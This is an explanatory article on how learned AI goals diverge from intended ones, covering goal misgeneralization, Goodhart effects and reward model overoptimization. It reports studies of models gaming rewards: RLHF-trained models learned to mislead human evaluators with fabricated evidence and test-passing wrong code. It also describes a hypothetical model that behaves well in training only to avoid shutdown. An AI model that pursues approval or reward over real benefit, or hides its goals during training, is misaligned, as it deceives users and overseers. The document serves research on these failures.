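# Conceptual closeness and outcome closeness of learned AI goals

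## Two senses in which a learned goal can be close to the intended one

Conceptual closeness and outcome closeness are two ways of comparing the goal an AI system learns in training with the goal its designers had in mind. The *intended goal* is what the designers want the system to pursue, including in situations they did not foresee. The *learned goal* is whatever goal best explains what the trained system does across situations, including new ones. Nobody writes the learned goal down, so researchers have to infer it from the system's behavior.

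A learned goal is *conceptually close* to the intended one if the two resemble each other in their description, in the concepts the system uses internally, or in the behavior they produce during training. It is *close in outcome* if strong pursuit of it leads to good results, judged by the intended goal. The two kinds of closeness often go together, so they are easy to confuse, but the first does not guarantee the second. A system that seeks people's approval can act for a long time like one that seeks their benefit, and a system that aims to pass the tests can write much the same code as one that aims to write correct code. Some writers on AI risk also hold that a future strongly optimized for slightly wrong values would be worth little, a claim known as value fragility. Calling an AI's goal "almost right" is therefore ambiguous unless the speaker specifies which kind of closeness they mean.

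### How training selects a policy

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, a program scores its actions, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring actions more likely. The scoring rule is the *reward function*. A parent who pays a child one coin per clean plate is using a reward function. Training produces a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions in each situation. A commuter who cycles on dry days and takes the bus in the rain is following a policy.

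The algorithm only favors policies that scored well in the situations that came up; it does not install the reward function inside the system. The range and frequency of those situations make up the *training distribution*. A neighbor who watches the commuter through a dry June cannot tell "cycle when it's dry" from "always cycle". Similarly, *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that if two candidate functions do equally well on the training data but differ elsewhere, the training score does not determine which one the model learns. That depends on the model's inductive biases (the kinds of solution it learns most readily) and on luck, such as the random numbers it started from.

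Their worked example shows how wide the gap can be. Alice teaches an assistant to book flights by showing it two of her past choices. The assistant assumes that she scores each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, and it searches for weights that reproduce her choices. Her real weights are −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for a stop and −3 for a night flight. In the first round, she chose a non-stop night flight costing 7 over a one-stop night flight costing 4 and a one-stop day flight costing 8. Her weights score her choice at −10 and the other two at −12 and −13. But weights of +1, −5 and +2 pick the same flight, with scores of 9, 1 and 3, and they also reproduce her choice in the second round. An assistant with those weights favors expensive night flights, and on the next list it books the flight Alice would rank last. The data contained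 no errors, but in both rounds Alice chose the only non-stop flight, so a large enough penalty for stops could reproduce her choices even with the wrong weights for cost and night flights.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, bases a model of AI motivation on this observation. Training favors whatever internal patterns lead to well-rewarded behavior, and very different motivations can all lead to that behavior.

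Many of the unintended goals that pass it are *proxies*. A proxy is a quantity that tracks the intended goal in some situations and that a system pursues, or its trainers reward, in place of that goal. A diner who picks restaurants by the length of the queue is using a proxy for good food. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect trained systems to pick up proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, because they rest on simpler features or bring reward more often along the way. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success but produced creatures that care more about food and love than about their number of descendants.

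### The coin at the end of the level

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents perform on levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The agent gets a fixed reward for reaching the coin and no other reward.

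Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin against the wall at the right-hand end. The agents became good at the game. When the researchers then moved the coin to random reachable spots, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

An agent that keeps moving right will hit many coins by accident, so coin counts need careful interpretation. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, their agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a crude policy that only cycled through rightward moves. They also found the trained agent jumping against the end wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it. As another check, Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, and their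 agent's rewards hardly changed. In the original runs, the agent missed the coin less often than a policy blind to it would have, so it may have kept a weak tendency to seek the coin, but that tendency can't have been strong.

"Go to the end", "go to the wall" and "move right" all fit what the agent did. To separate the last two, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, so "move right" is the better description. But the critic (the part of the network that estimates future reward and guides the policy's training) gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. Two parts of one trained system had therefore learned different proxies, neither of them the coin. Later accounts simplify this result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the agent as heading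 for the coin's original location, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes it as having learned to go to the end of the level. These simplifications do no harm in a summary, but any description of a learned goal is a hypothesis, and the agent's behavior in the next unfamiliar situation can overturn it.

This is called *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. It doesn't include ordinary incompetence. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit colored spheres in an order it did not know, and that learned in training to follow a partner who knew the order. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When they swapped the partner for one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent navigated the terrain skillfully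 but kept following the partner, even though it could observe the penalties it was receiving, and scored far lower than it would have by moving randomly.

The reward in CoinRun was correct, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin. A faulty reward therefore doesn't explain the failure either. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes an incorrect specification, which leads to specification gaming, from one that is merely underspecified, so that several goals fit the training data.

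Very little extra information can close the gap. In Langosco and colleagues' runs, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find them anywhere in the level. Armstrong and colleagues, using a proprietary method, had their agent produce two candidate reward functions and asked a human to choose between them. With that single choice, the agent reached the coin in 71.70% of levels, clearly better than the crude policy.

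However, someone has to know which variation to include. The coin's position is an obvious candidate once the result is known. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay constant throughout any training run, such as the absence of a pandemic, and nobody can vary them all. They also concede that researchers built many of the known cases on purpose, so these cases show that the failure can happen but are weak evidence of how often it does.

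### What a wrong goal costs

To compare outcomes one needs a unit of loss, and the usual one is *regret*: the value lost, by the intended goal, through following a given policy instead of the best one. A driver who takes 40 minutes to reach the airport when the best route takes 25 has a regret of 15 minutes. In the notation of Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, the regret of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ is

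$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

where $R$ is the intended goal and $V^{R}$ is the total reward that a policy can expect under it, with later rewards counting for less.

The running example is a mouse in a maze whose cheese is usually in the top-left corner. When the cheese is there, a policy of going to the corner has zero regret. Only levels with the cheese elsewhere distinguish "go to the corner" from "go to the cheese". Suppose such levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training, and total reward ranges from 0 to 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner then has an average regret of at most $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 1%, this policy is nearly optimal in training, and a training method that stops within 1% of the best possible score may produce it. Now suppose that after training, such levels make up a share $\beta$, and the mouse's regret on each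 is more than $C$. Its average regret then exceeds $\beta C$. If $\beta$ is 90% and $C$ is 0.5, the policy that had an average regret of at most 0.01 in training now has one of more than 0.45.

In this example, the situations change while the mouse stays the same. The results of pursuing a learned goal can also diverge from those of the intended goal because the system gets better at searching. *Optimization pressure* is how hard a system searches for options that score high on its goal, for instance how many options it compares. Someone who picks the flat with the best photographs from three listings will probably end up somewhere decent, but with three thousand listings, there is a good chance that the best photographs were taken with a wide-angle lens that makes the flat look bigger than it is.

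### Four combinations

With both kinds of closeness in hand, a learned goal can have both, either one or neither.

The agent that Shah and colleagues trained with the coin in varied positions learned a goal that is close to the intended one in both senses. It looks for coins, and it gets them wherever they are.

Happiness is a common example of a goal that is close in concept but not in outcome. *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, an essay from an online forum on AI risk, describes a hypothetical AI that cares about "making people happy". In training it tells jokes, buys flowers and listens to people. Once it is far more capable, it locks each human in a heavily defended cell and pumps them full of opiates. Its concept of happiness matched ours in every case that came up while it was weak, but differed in extreme cases that only a powerful system could bring about. The essay argues that the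 AI may understand the human concept perfectly well and still pursue its own.

The essay compares the first AI with a second that behaves equally well in training but does not aim at any concept of happiness. Instead, it has a mixture of other drives, such as for energy and memory, whose balance happened to produce that behavior. One commenter objects that the first case is just a version of the second, since both AIs ended up with a wrong goal. The objection seems right about outcomes but is less convincing about concepts, because fixing the first AI requires a better-fitting concept, while fixing the second requires getting it to pursue a single concept at all.

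A learned goal can therefore be conceptually close to the intended one in one sense but not in another, and similarity of training behavior seems to be the weakest sense. Shah and colleagues describe an extreme case, a hypothetical model that has a quite different goal but acts in training exactly as the intended model would, because it knows that bad behavior would get it shut down. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes the general point that identical behavior in training can lead to radically different results in deployment, depending on what motivated it.

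Even how similar two goals' descriptions are depends on who is judging. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time, though many people would call the red line the closer match.

Goals that are close only in outcome get less attention. A comment on the essay *Values determined by "stopping" properties* distinguishes values that end up arbitrarily distant from values that end up arbitrarily bad. If someone's values are a point in a space of a hundred dimensions, and only ten of those matter much to that person, the other ninety could drift arbitrarily far without making the outcome much worse for them. An AI with the right view of suffering but very foreign tastes in music and architecture might differ from its designers in many dimensions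 and still do them almost no harm.

A learned goal can be close to the intended one in neither sense. If a programmer mistakenly put a minus sign in front of the coin's reward, the agent would learn to avoid the coin. This is the least worrying kind of wrong goal, because developers notice it during training and fix it.

The word "misalignment" can cover all of these cases. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophy paper on arguments for AI catastrophe, finds that definitions of the term share a core idea of goals or behaviors that are unintended or undesirable from a human point of view. It also considers a much stronger definition, "rapid swamping", on which an agent values some goal so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the disvalue of disempowering humanity. The agent that ran past the coin clearly meets the first definition but falls far short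 of the second. An argument that starts from the first definition and ends in catastrophe still has to show that the learned goal would lead to outcomes far from the intended ones. Likewise, someone who cites a close resemblance between the goals as a reason for calm has to show that the outcomes would also be close.

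## How strong optimization separates two nearly identical goals

Someone who picks a flat by its photographs uses the same proxy whether there are three listings or three thousand, and the photographs are equally informative about a typical flat. The longer search goes wrong because it ends at an atypical flat. Economists and AI researchers call this effect Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes how optimization magnifies small gaps between the stated goal and the real one.

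### Why the search ends where the proxy is wrong

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy score of an option as

$$M = G + \xi$$

where $G$ is its true value, judged by the intended goal, and $\xi$ is the error. For the flats, $G$ is how good the flat is to live in and $\xi$ is whatever the wide-angle lens adds.

The search ranks options by the sum of value and error, so a point of error helps an option as much as a point of value. With few options, the winning score is modest, and options of fairly high value are common enough to reach it. As the number of options grows, the winning score rises, and only options with exceptional value, exceptional error or some of both can reach it. The likely winner depends on which of these is most common among options with scores that high. If superb flats are rarer than mediocre ones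 with superb photographs, the top of a very long list will consist of mediocre flats with superb photographs.

A proxy can correlate strongly with the goal overall and still fail under strong optimization, because correlation is an average over all options and the extreme ones are often too few to affect it much. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate how much correlation is needed when the error follows a power law, meaning that the chance of an error larger than $x$ falls only like a power of $x$, so huge errors are relatively common. With a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than roughly the top half of the options can be counterproductive. With 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are rules of thumb for one family of errors.

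El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system whose users drift toward whatever they have already seen. The proxy estimated user satisfaction correctly except that it assumed too little drift, and its correlation with true satisfaction was 0.8. Among 100,000 randomly drawn versions of the system, the highest true score was 56,539. The version with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, less than 2% of that maximum. They call this example suggestive rather than compelling, which seems right for a model with one simulated user and a made-up satisfaction formula.

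### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms by which a proxy and a goal come apart.

In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for noise. A coach who drafts basketball players by height alone gets players whose basketball ability is, on average, less exceptional than their height. Every imperfect proxy has this problem. The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this is just the irreducible error of an imperfect correlation and has little to do with things going unexpectedly wrong. The objection has some merit, since a coach who knows only the players' heights may have no better option than to take the tallest.

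*Extremal* Goodhart is more dangerous because the proxy takes its highest values in circumstances unlike those in which anyone checked it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit, so the usual relation between readings and storm damage no longer holds. Similarly, a straight line fitted to a curve that only looks straight over the observed range stops fitting outside that range. Another case is the hypothetical AI that makes people happy with flowers while it is weak and with opiates once it is powerful.

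*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone's intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal. For example, a teacher can raise grades by changing them in the register, without students learning anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a reward model (a neural network trained on human or AI judgments to predict how good an output is) may learn to score long answers higher. Selecting for its score then produces longer answers that are no better.

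*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. In the standard story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. In the AI version, a system deliberately manipulates the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* considered the models of 2022 too weak to do this, and warned that its findings might stop holding once models could.

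### A closer proxy with a worse result

A calculation shows the difference between the regressional and the extremal kind. Suppose the true values $V$ of a large pool of options follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Proxy A is $V$ plus independent normal noise. Its correlation with $V$ is $1/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, so a correlation of 0.9 requires $\sigma \approx 0.48$.

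Proxy B equals $V$ exactly, except that one option in 10,000 is a trap, which scores 10 and has a true value of −5. With $p = 0.0001$ as the share of traps, the covariance of B with the true value is about $1 - 51p$, and the two variances are about $1 + 99p$ and $1 + 24p$. The correlation is therefore

$$\frac{0.9949}{\sqrt{1.0099 \times 1.0024}} \approx 0.989$$

B is a much closer proxy than A by correlation. It is also closer by description, because it gives exactly the right answer in 9,999 cases out of 10,000, while A almost never does.

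An optimizer now picks the option with the highest score. Under A, the expected true value of its pick is 0.9 times the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. That maximum is about 1.54 for 10 draws and 4.38 for 100,000, so A yields about 1.4 and 3.9. Under B, the pick is the truly best option unless the sample contains a trap. With 10 options, the chance of a trap is 0.1%, and the expected true value is $0.999 \times 1.54 - 0.001 \times 5 \approx 1.5$. With 100,000 options, the expected number of traps is ten, and the chance of having none is $0.9999^{100{,}000}$, or about 1 in 22,000. No ordinary option will score close to 10, so the pick is almost certainly a trap, with a true value of −5.

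| Options compared | Expected true value, proxy A | Expected true value, proxy B | Chance of a trap among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 1% |
| 400 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | −1.7 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | −5.0 | over 99.99% |

Proxy A consistently loses a tenth of the achievable value on average. Proxy B does better up to nearly 400 options, and then its results collapse. Testing would probably not reveal the problem in time, because a tester would have to inspect about 30,000 random options to have a 95% chance of finding a single trap.

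The size of the loss is an assumption of this example. If the trap options had been worth 4 instead of −5, B would have remained an excellent proxy at any number of options. Under strong selection, the outcome depends on how much the highest-scoring options are worth, which neither the correlation nor the share of correct answers measures.

### Light and heavy tails

Whether extreme scores come from value or from error depends on how quickly each becomes rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$, and *light-tailed* otherwise. Heights are light-tailed, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person. Wealth is heavy-tailed, so if a random group of a hundred people owns a billion dollars in total, one of them very likely owns nearly all of it.

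Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, apply this distinction to the training of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to produce outputs that score high on a reward model. Since the reward model always has some error, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, which is the model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

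$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

where $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ are the probabilities of output $x$ under the new model and the base model. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically. The hope is that a model that stays close to the base model also stays where the reward model is accurate.

Kwa and colleagues prove that this hope fails if the reward is heavy-tailed. Raising the combined probability of all outputs that score above some high threshold $t$ to $c/t$ increases the average score by roughly $c$ or more, because a share $c/t$ of outputs now scores more than $t$. The penalty is roughly $c/t$ times the logarithm of the factor by which that probability grew.

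Suppose, for example, that an output of the base model scores above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, and let $c = 10$. Outputs above the threshold then score $1.5t$ on average. With $t = 10{,}000$, one output in a thousand now scores above the threshold, which raises the average score by about 15, and the divergence is about 0.02. With $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, the gain is the same but the divergence is only about 0.0003. If the probability were $e^{-t}$, which is light-tailed, the divergence would stay at about 10 however high the threshold.

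When the tail is heavy, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while acting almost exactly like the base model. If error causes the huge scores, the outputs are no better than the base model's. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, although the optimization only fails to improve the outputs.

If value and error are instead both light-tailed and independent, and value has no upper limit, the true value grows without limit as developers relax the penalty. A simpler model of optimization, which picks at random among all options scoring above a threshold, gives similar results under slightly stronger assumptions. As the threshold rises, the expected true value falls back to that of a random option if error is heavy-tailed and value has a sufficiently lighter tail, but it keeps rising if error is light-tailed.

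This bears on a popular argument for worrying about slightly wrong goals, which Carlsmith reconstructs in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. According to the argument, two similar utility functions may correlate within a restricted range of options, but extreme optimization searches a far larger space, where the correlation breaks down. The option that scores highest on the slightly wrong function then scores no better on the true one than a random option. Carlsmith adds that the argument is not conclusive and that its defenders need to say much more about when and why the correlation breaks down. The theorems of Kwa and colleagues supply a partial answer. The argument's conclusion holds when the error is heavy-tailed, but it is false for proxy A, even though proxy A also has error.

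Whether the error is independent of the value matters as much as how heavy the tails are. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the value is standard normal and the error is normal with variance 4 when the value lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Both are light-tailed, and the error averages zero at every level of value. Strong selection still favors mediocre options, because only they have errors large enough to reach the highest scores. The paper gives the limit of the expected value as 0. A direct calculation gives 1, because options near the top of the mediocre range need slightly smaller errors to reach the same score. With either limit, the expected value stops rising while the score keeps increasing. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the tail of the error gets thicker as the true value gets lower. Maximizing the proxy then eventually makes the outcome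 infinitely bad, although the error has the same mean and variance at every level of value.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether the error in two small open reward models is heavy-tailed or light-tailed. On 16,000 outputs from a chat model, the scores of the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, were approximately normal. Its scores on strings of random tokens were harder to interpret. They also searched for strings with extreme scores, but producing the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a divergence of more than 13. They conclude that these reward models are probably light-tailed. However, other researchers have found that quality falls when language models are trained too hard against a reward model, which should not happen if the error is light-tailed and independent of value. Kwa and colleagues favor the explanation that error and value are not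 independent in practice.

### Walls that turn the search aside

Picking from a pool is a simplified picture of training, which usually improves one policy step by step. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically how this gradual process can first help and then harm.

A list of numbers $\eta$ can describe a policy by recording how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. The policy's total reward is then $\eta \cdot R$, the sum of each frequency times the reward for that action in that situation. The lists that policies can achieve form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and optimizing it means moving as far as possible in that direction without leaving the polytope. The difference between two reward functions is the angle between their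 directions.

A walker in a fenced field is supposed to get as far north as possible, but she follows a compass that points north-east. Her first 100 meters take her 71 meters north. Then she reaches a fence that runs 20 degrees south of east. Walking along it still takes her further in the compass's direction, so she follows it for another 100 meters. She gains 42 meters in that direction but moves 34 meters south.

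Training on a proxy works the same way. As long as the policy is inside the solid and the angle between the rewards is less than 90 degrees, improving the proxy reward also improves the true reward. When the path reaches a face of the solid, it bends, and the new direction may lead away from the true goal. Each further face bends the path again, with the same risk. As the path continues, it turns further from the proxy's direction and makes less proxy progress per unit of distance, which is why late optimization is the dangerous part.

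To see how common the decline is, Karwowski and colleagues generated small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, with random pairs of rewards at varying angles. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. The exact figure is a weak guide to practical training, because nobody designs a proxy by mixing a true reward with a random one, and because it counts even tiny drops.

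The same geometry yields a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designers are confident that the angle between the proxy $R_1$ and the true reward is at most $\theta$. They should stop before the first step for which

$$\frac{\eta_{i+1} \cdot R_1 - \eta_i \cdot R_1}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\, \lVert R_1 \rVert$$

where the length $\lVert R_1 \rVert$ counts only the part of the reward that can make a difference between policies. The left side is the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance. It equals $\lVert R_1 \rVert$ times the cosine of the angle between the step and the proxy, so the condition holds once that angle exceeds $90° - \theta$. At that point, some reward function within $\theta$ of the proxy lies at more than 90 degrees to the step and would fall. The walker's compass is off by 45 degrees and the fence runs at 65 degrees to her compass direction, so the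 rule tells her to stop at the fence.

In the experiments, the rule prevented every decline. It also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops to guard against the worst reward function within the angle, even when the true reward would have kept rising. The loss was smaller for small angles. The guarantee depends on the estimate of $\theta$. If the true reward lies outside the assumed angle, the result can be as bad as with no rule.

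### A means rewarded as an end

Even a small angle can be too large if the solid has an awkward shape. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show this for the natural mistake of treating a means as an end. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant that learns from such choices can easily come to value vegetables for their own sake, even when the person only wants to be healthy.

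Their example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay".

| State | True reward per step | Effect of "move" |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability $\epsilon$ |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | Reaches the terminal goal |
| Terminal goal | $M$, a large number | Returns to the common state |

"Stay" keeps the agent in the common state or at the instrumental goal, but nothing keeps it at the terminal goal. The best policy is always to move, with an average reward per step of

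$$\frac{\epsilon (M-1)}{1 + 2\epsilon}$$

With $M = 200$ and $\epsilon = 1/100$, a full round lasts 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state. It yields a reward of 199, or about 1.95 per step.

Now suppose the proxy matches the true reward everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where it gives 10, a twentieth of $M$. A full round yields a proxy reward of 210 in 102 steps, or about 2.06 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal yields 10 per step. An agent that maximizes the proxy therefore stays there permanently. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst any policy can do in this world.

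Marklund and colleagues express the general mistake as a blend of $1-\beta$ parts true reward and $\beta$ parts a state's *value*, meaning the future reward it leads to under the best policy, relative to the average. They prove that for any fixed $\beta$, however small, maximizing the blend yields −1, the worst possible outcome, once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. In the world with $M = 200$ and $\epsilon = 1/100$, maximizing the blend does no harm until $\beta$ reaches about 1.5%, above which it yields the worst outcome.

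The slighter the confusion of means and ends, the more extreme the world has to be for the confusion to ruin a task, so a slight confusion does not ruin every task. For a $\beta$ of 1%, the conditions in the proof require $M$ to exceed 90,000. No policy can visit the terminal goal often, so the achievable visit frequencies form a very flat triangle. The true reward vector points almost at right angles to the triangle's long upper edge, and tilting it slightly is enough to make a different corner the best one.

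This confusion is easy to produce because the standard way of learning rewards from human choices assumes that people compare two clips of behavior only by the rewards within them, when people also consider what the clips lead up to. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps with what follows in mind, the reward learned from unlimited data equals the value, up to a constant. They cite a known case from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to use a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

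They expect the problem wherever the states with high reward can't be visited often but some state with high value and low reward can be. The theorem covers only the three-state world.

### When the two goals stay together

Much of this mathematics also describes cases where strong optimization of a flawed proxy turns out fine. The best understood is the one in which value and error are both normal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow them to be correlated and find that among options scoring above a high threshold $m$, the expected true value is approximately

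$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\, m$$

where $a$ is the variance of the value, $b$ that of the error and $c$ their covariance. For proxy A, the fraction is 0.81. As long as value varies more than error does, the fraction is positive, and a higher score keeps bringing higher value. Within the selected group, the correlation between score and value does shrink toward zero, so the score becomes almost useless for ranking the finalists. But they are all very good, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign.

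Heavy-tailed error can be harmless too, if true value has an even heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when both follow power laws and the error has the thinner tail, the proxy becomes a nearly perfect measure of true value among the top options. This may apply to an investor who picks start-ups using noisy profit forecasts, if real successes are more extreme than the forecasting errors.

None of these results holds under every kind of dependence between error and value. Majka and El-Mhamdi also study a value that can't fall below zero, combined with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest when the value is low. Selection then drives the value down to zero, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter, the opposite of what the independent cases suggest. Proxies that omit something people value may create a similar dependence, because resources used for what the proxy measures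 are no longer available for the rest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2020 that, under certain assumptions, optimizing such a proxy can lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes.

Developers can also cap the reward, which rules out catastrophic Goodhart. But as Kwa and colleagues point out, if a trading system's reward for profit stops rising beyond some amount and stops falling beyond some loss, the system has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

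The remaining protection is a weak search, whether developers limit it on purpose or the system just isn't good at it. *Embedded Agency* notes that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart, and proxy B was the better choice for anyone comparing fewer than a few hundred options. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Google DeepMind researcher Dragan (2024) said that imperfect learned goals had so far done limited harm because systems could not yet optimize them very well in new situations. In her view, the big risks begin when they can.

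## Approval in place of benefit

Developers usually want an AI assistant to benefit its users, but they can't measure the benefit of every answer, so they often train it on people's approval instead. As long as people approve of what is good for them, an assistant that aims for approval is as useful as one that aims for benefit. Whether this remains true once the assistant gets better at winning approval depends on how its actions lead to approval.

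### From action to approval

The *evaluator* is the person, model or program whose judgment decides the reward. Suppose a homeowner hires a roofer to fix a leak and then rates him online. She can't watch him work, but he shows her photographs afterwards. They lead her to believe that the roof is sound, so she gives him five stars, which the rating site turns into a score. The roofer's actions affect what she sees, which affects what she believes, then whether she approves, and finally what the site records. Her benefit depends on the actual condition of the roof, which she won't discover until the next storm.

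Approval and benefit can diverge at each step. The photographs may leave out the bad corner, or they may show it and the customer may not recognize a bad repair. She may know that the repair will only last a year and still give five stars because the roofer was charming. The site may predict his score from other customers' reviews and get it wrong. The same failures occur with AI assistants when an assistant takes actions that the user never sees, when it argues persuasively for a wrong answer, when the user enjoys flattery, or when a reward model mispredicts the user's rating.

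Better information can close the gaps in what the homeowner sees and believes, but it does nothing about her weakness for charm.

### Six goals, one training record

Suppose every customer so far has inspected their roof with an expert, judged it correctly and rated it fairly. The roofer could have had any of several goals and earned the same star ratings. The table shows what each goal would lead to if he later became very good at influencing what customers see and believe.

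| Goal | What the skilled roofer does |
|---|---|
| The customer's benefit | Repairs the roof and tells her about rot that she hadn't noticed |
| Approval now | Fixes whatever the photographs will show, and charms her |
| Approval in hindsight, say after one winter | Makes the roof last one winter, or convinces her that the new leak is somebody else's fault |
| Approval upon reflection (what she would think if she knew all the facts and had time to consider them) | Repairs the roof, because changing her actual opinion gains him nothing |
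| The reward model's score | Does whatever the site's prediction program scores highly, even if no customer would like it |
| The recorded reward | Breaks into the site's database and changes his score |

Most of these goals are close to benefit in description. Approval upon reflection is arguably the closest in outcome, but nobody can observe it. Developers can only reward a proxy they hope will track it, and they would also have to specify what counts as reflection.

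In CoinRun, the reward was correct, and the training record fit the coin and the wall equally well. Real evaluators, however, make mistakes. When an evaluator marks down an honest answer or marks up a misleading one, an assistant that pursues benefit earns less reward than one that pursues approval. Benefit therefore fits a realistic training record slightly worse than approval does, and the recorded reward fits it perfectly by definition. This does not settle which goal a system learns, because training also favors goals that are easy to learn, and an assistant may have no such goal, only a habit of agreeing with people. But evaluators' mistakes still push training away from benefit, and more data of the same kind does not remove that push.

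### Answers that convince without being right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested with human participants how well people's judgments of an output match its correctness. They distinguished three rewards: whether the output is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and the automatic estimate of that judgment used in training.

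One of their models answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained one version against a general reward model, built from people's preferences between chatbot answers, and another against a specific reward model, built from human judgments of such arguments. A second model wrote programs. A pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a couple of simple tests, so the researchers rewarded this model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The correlation between this rule and human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between the humans' own verdicts.

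The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers, at three minutes per answer, and ten students to judge the programs, at ten minutes per program. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
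|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The people who judged the model with the specific reward were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing at random between the two possible answers.

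The change was in the outputs and not in the evaluators' effort, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's. Both versions of the question-answering model made up evidence, but after training the evidence was more convincing and the arguments were no longer self-contradictory. The wrong programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. The programs often passed all of these tests, even though the students wrote them after training had ended. The model had therefore learned something about how people check programs in general, beyond the two tests that earned it reward.

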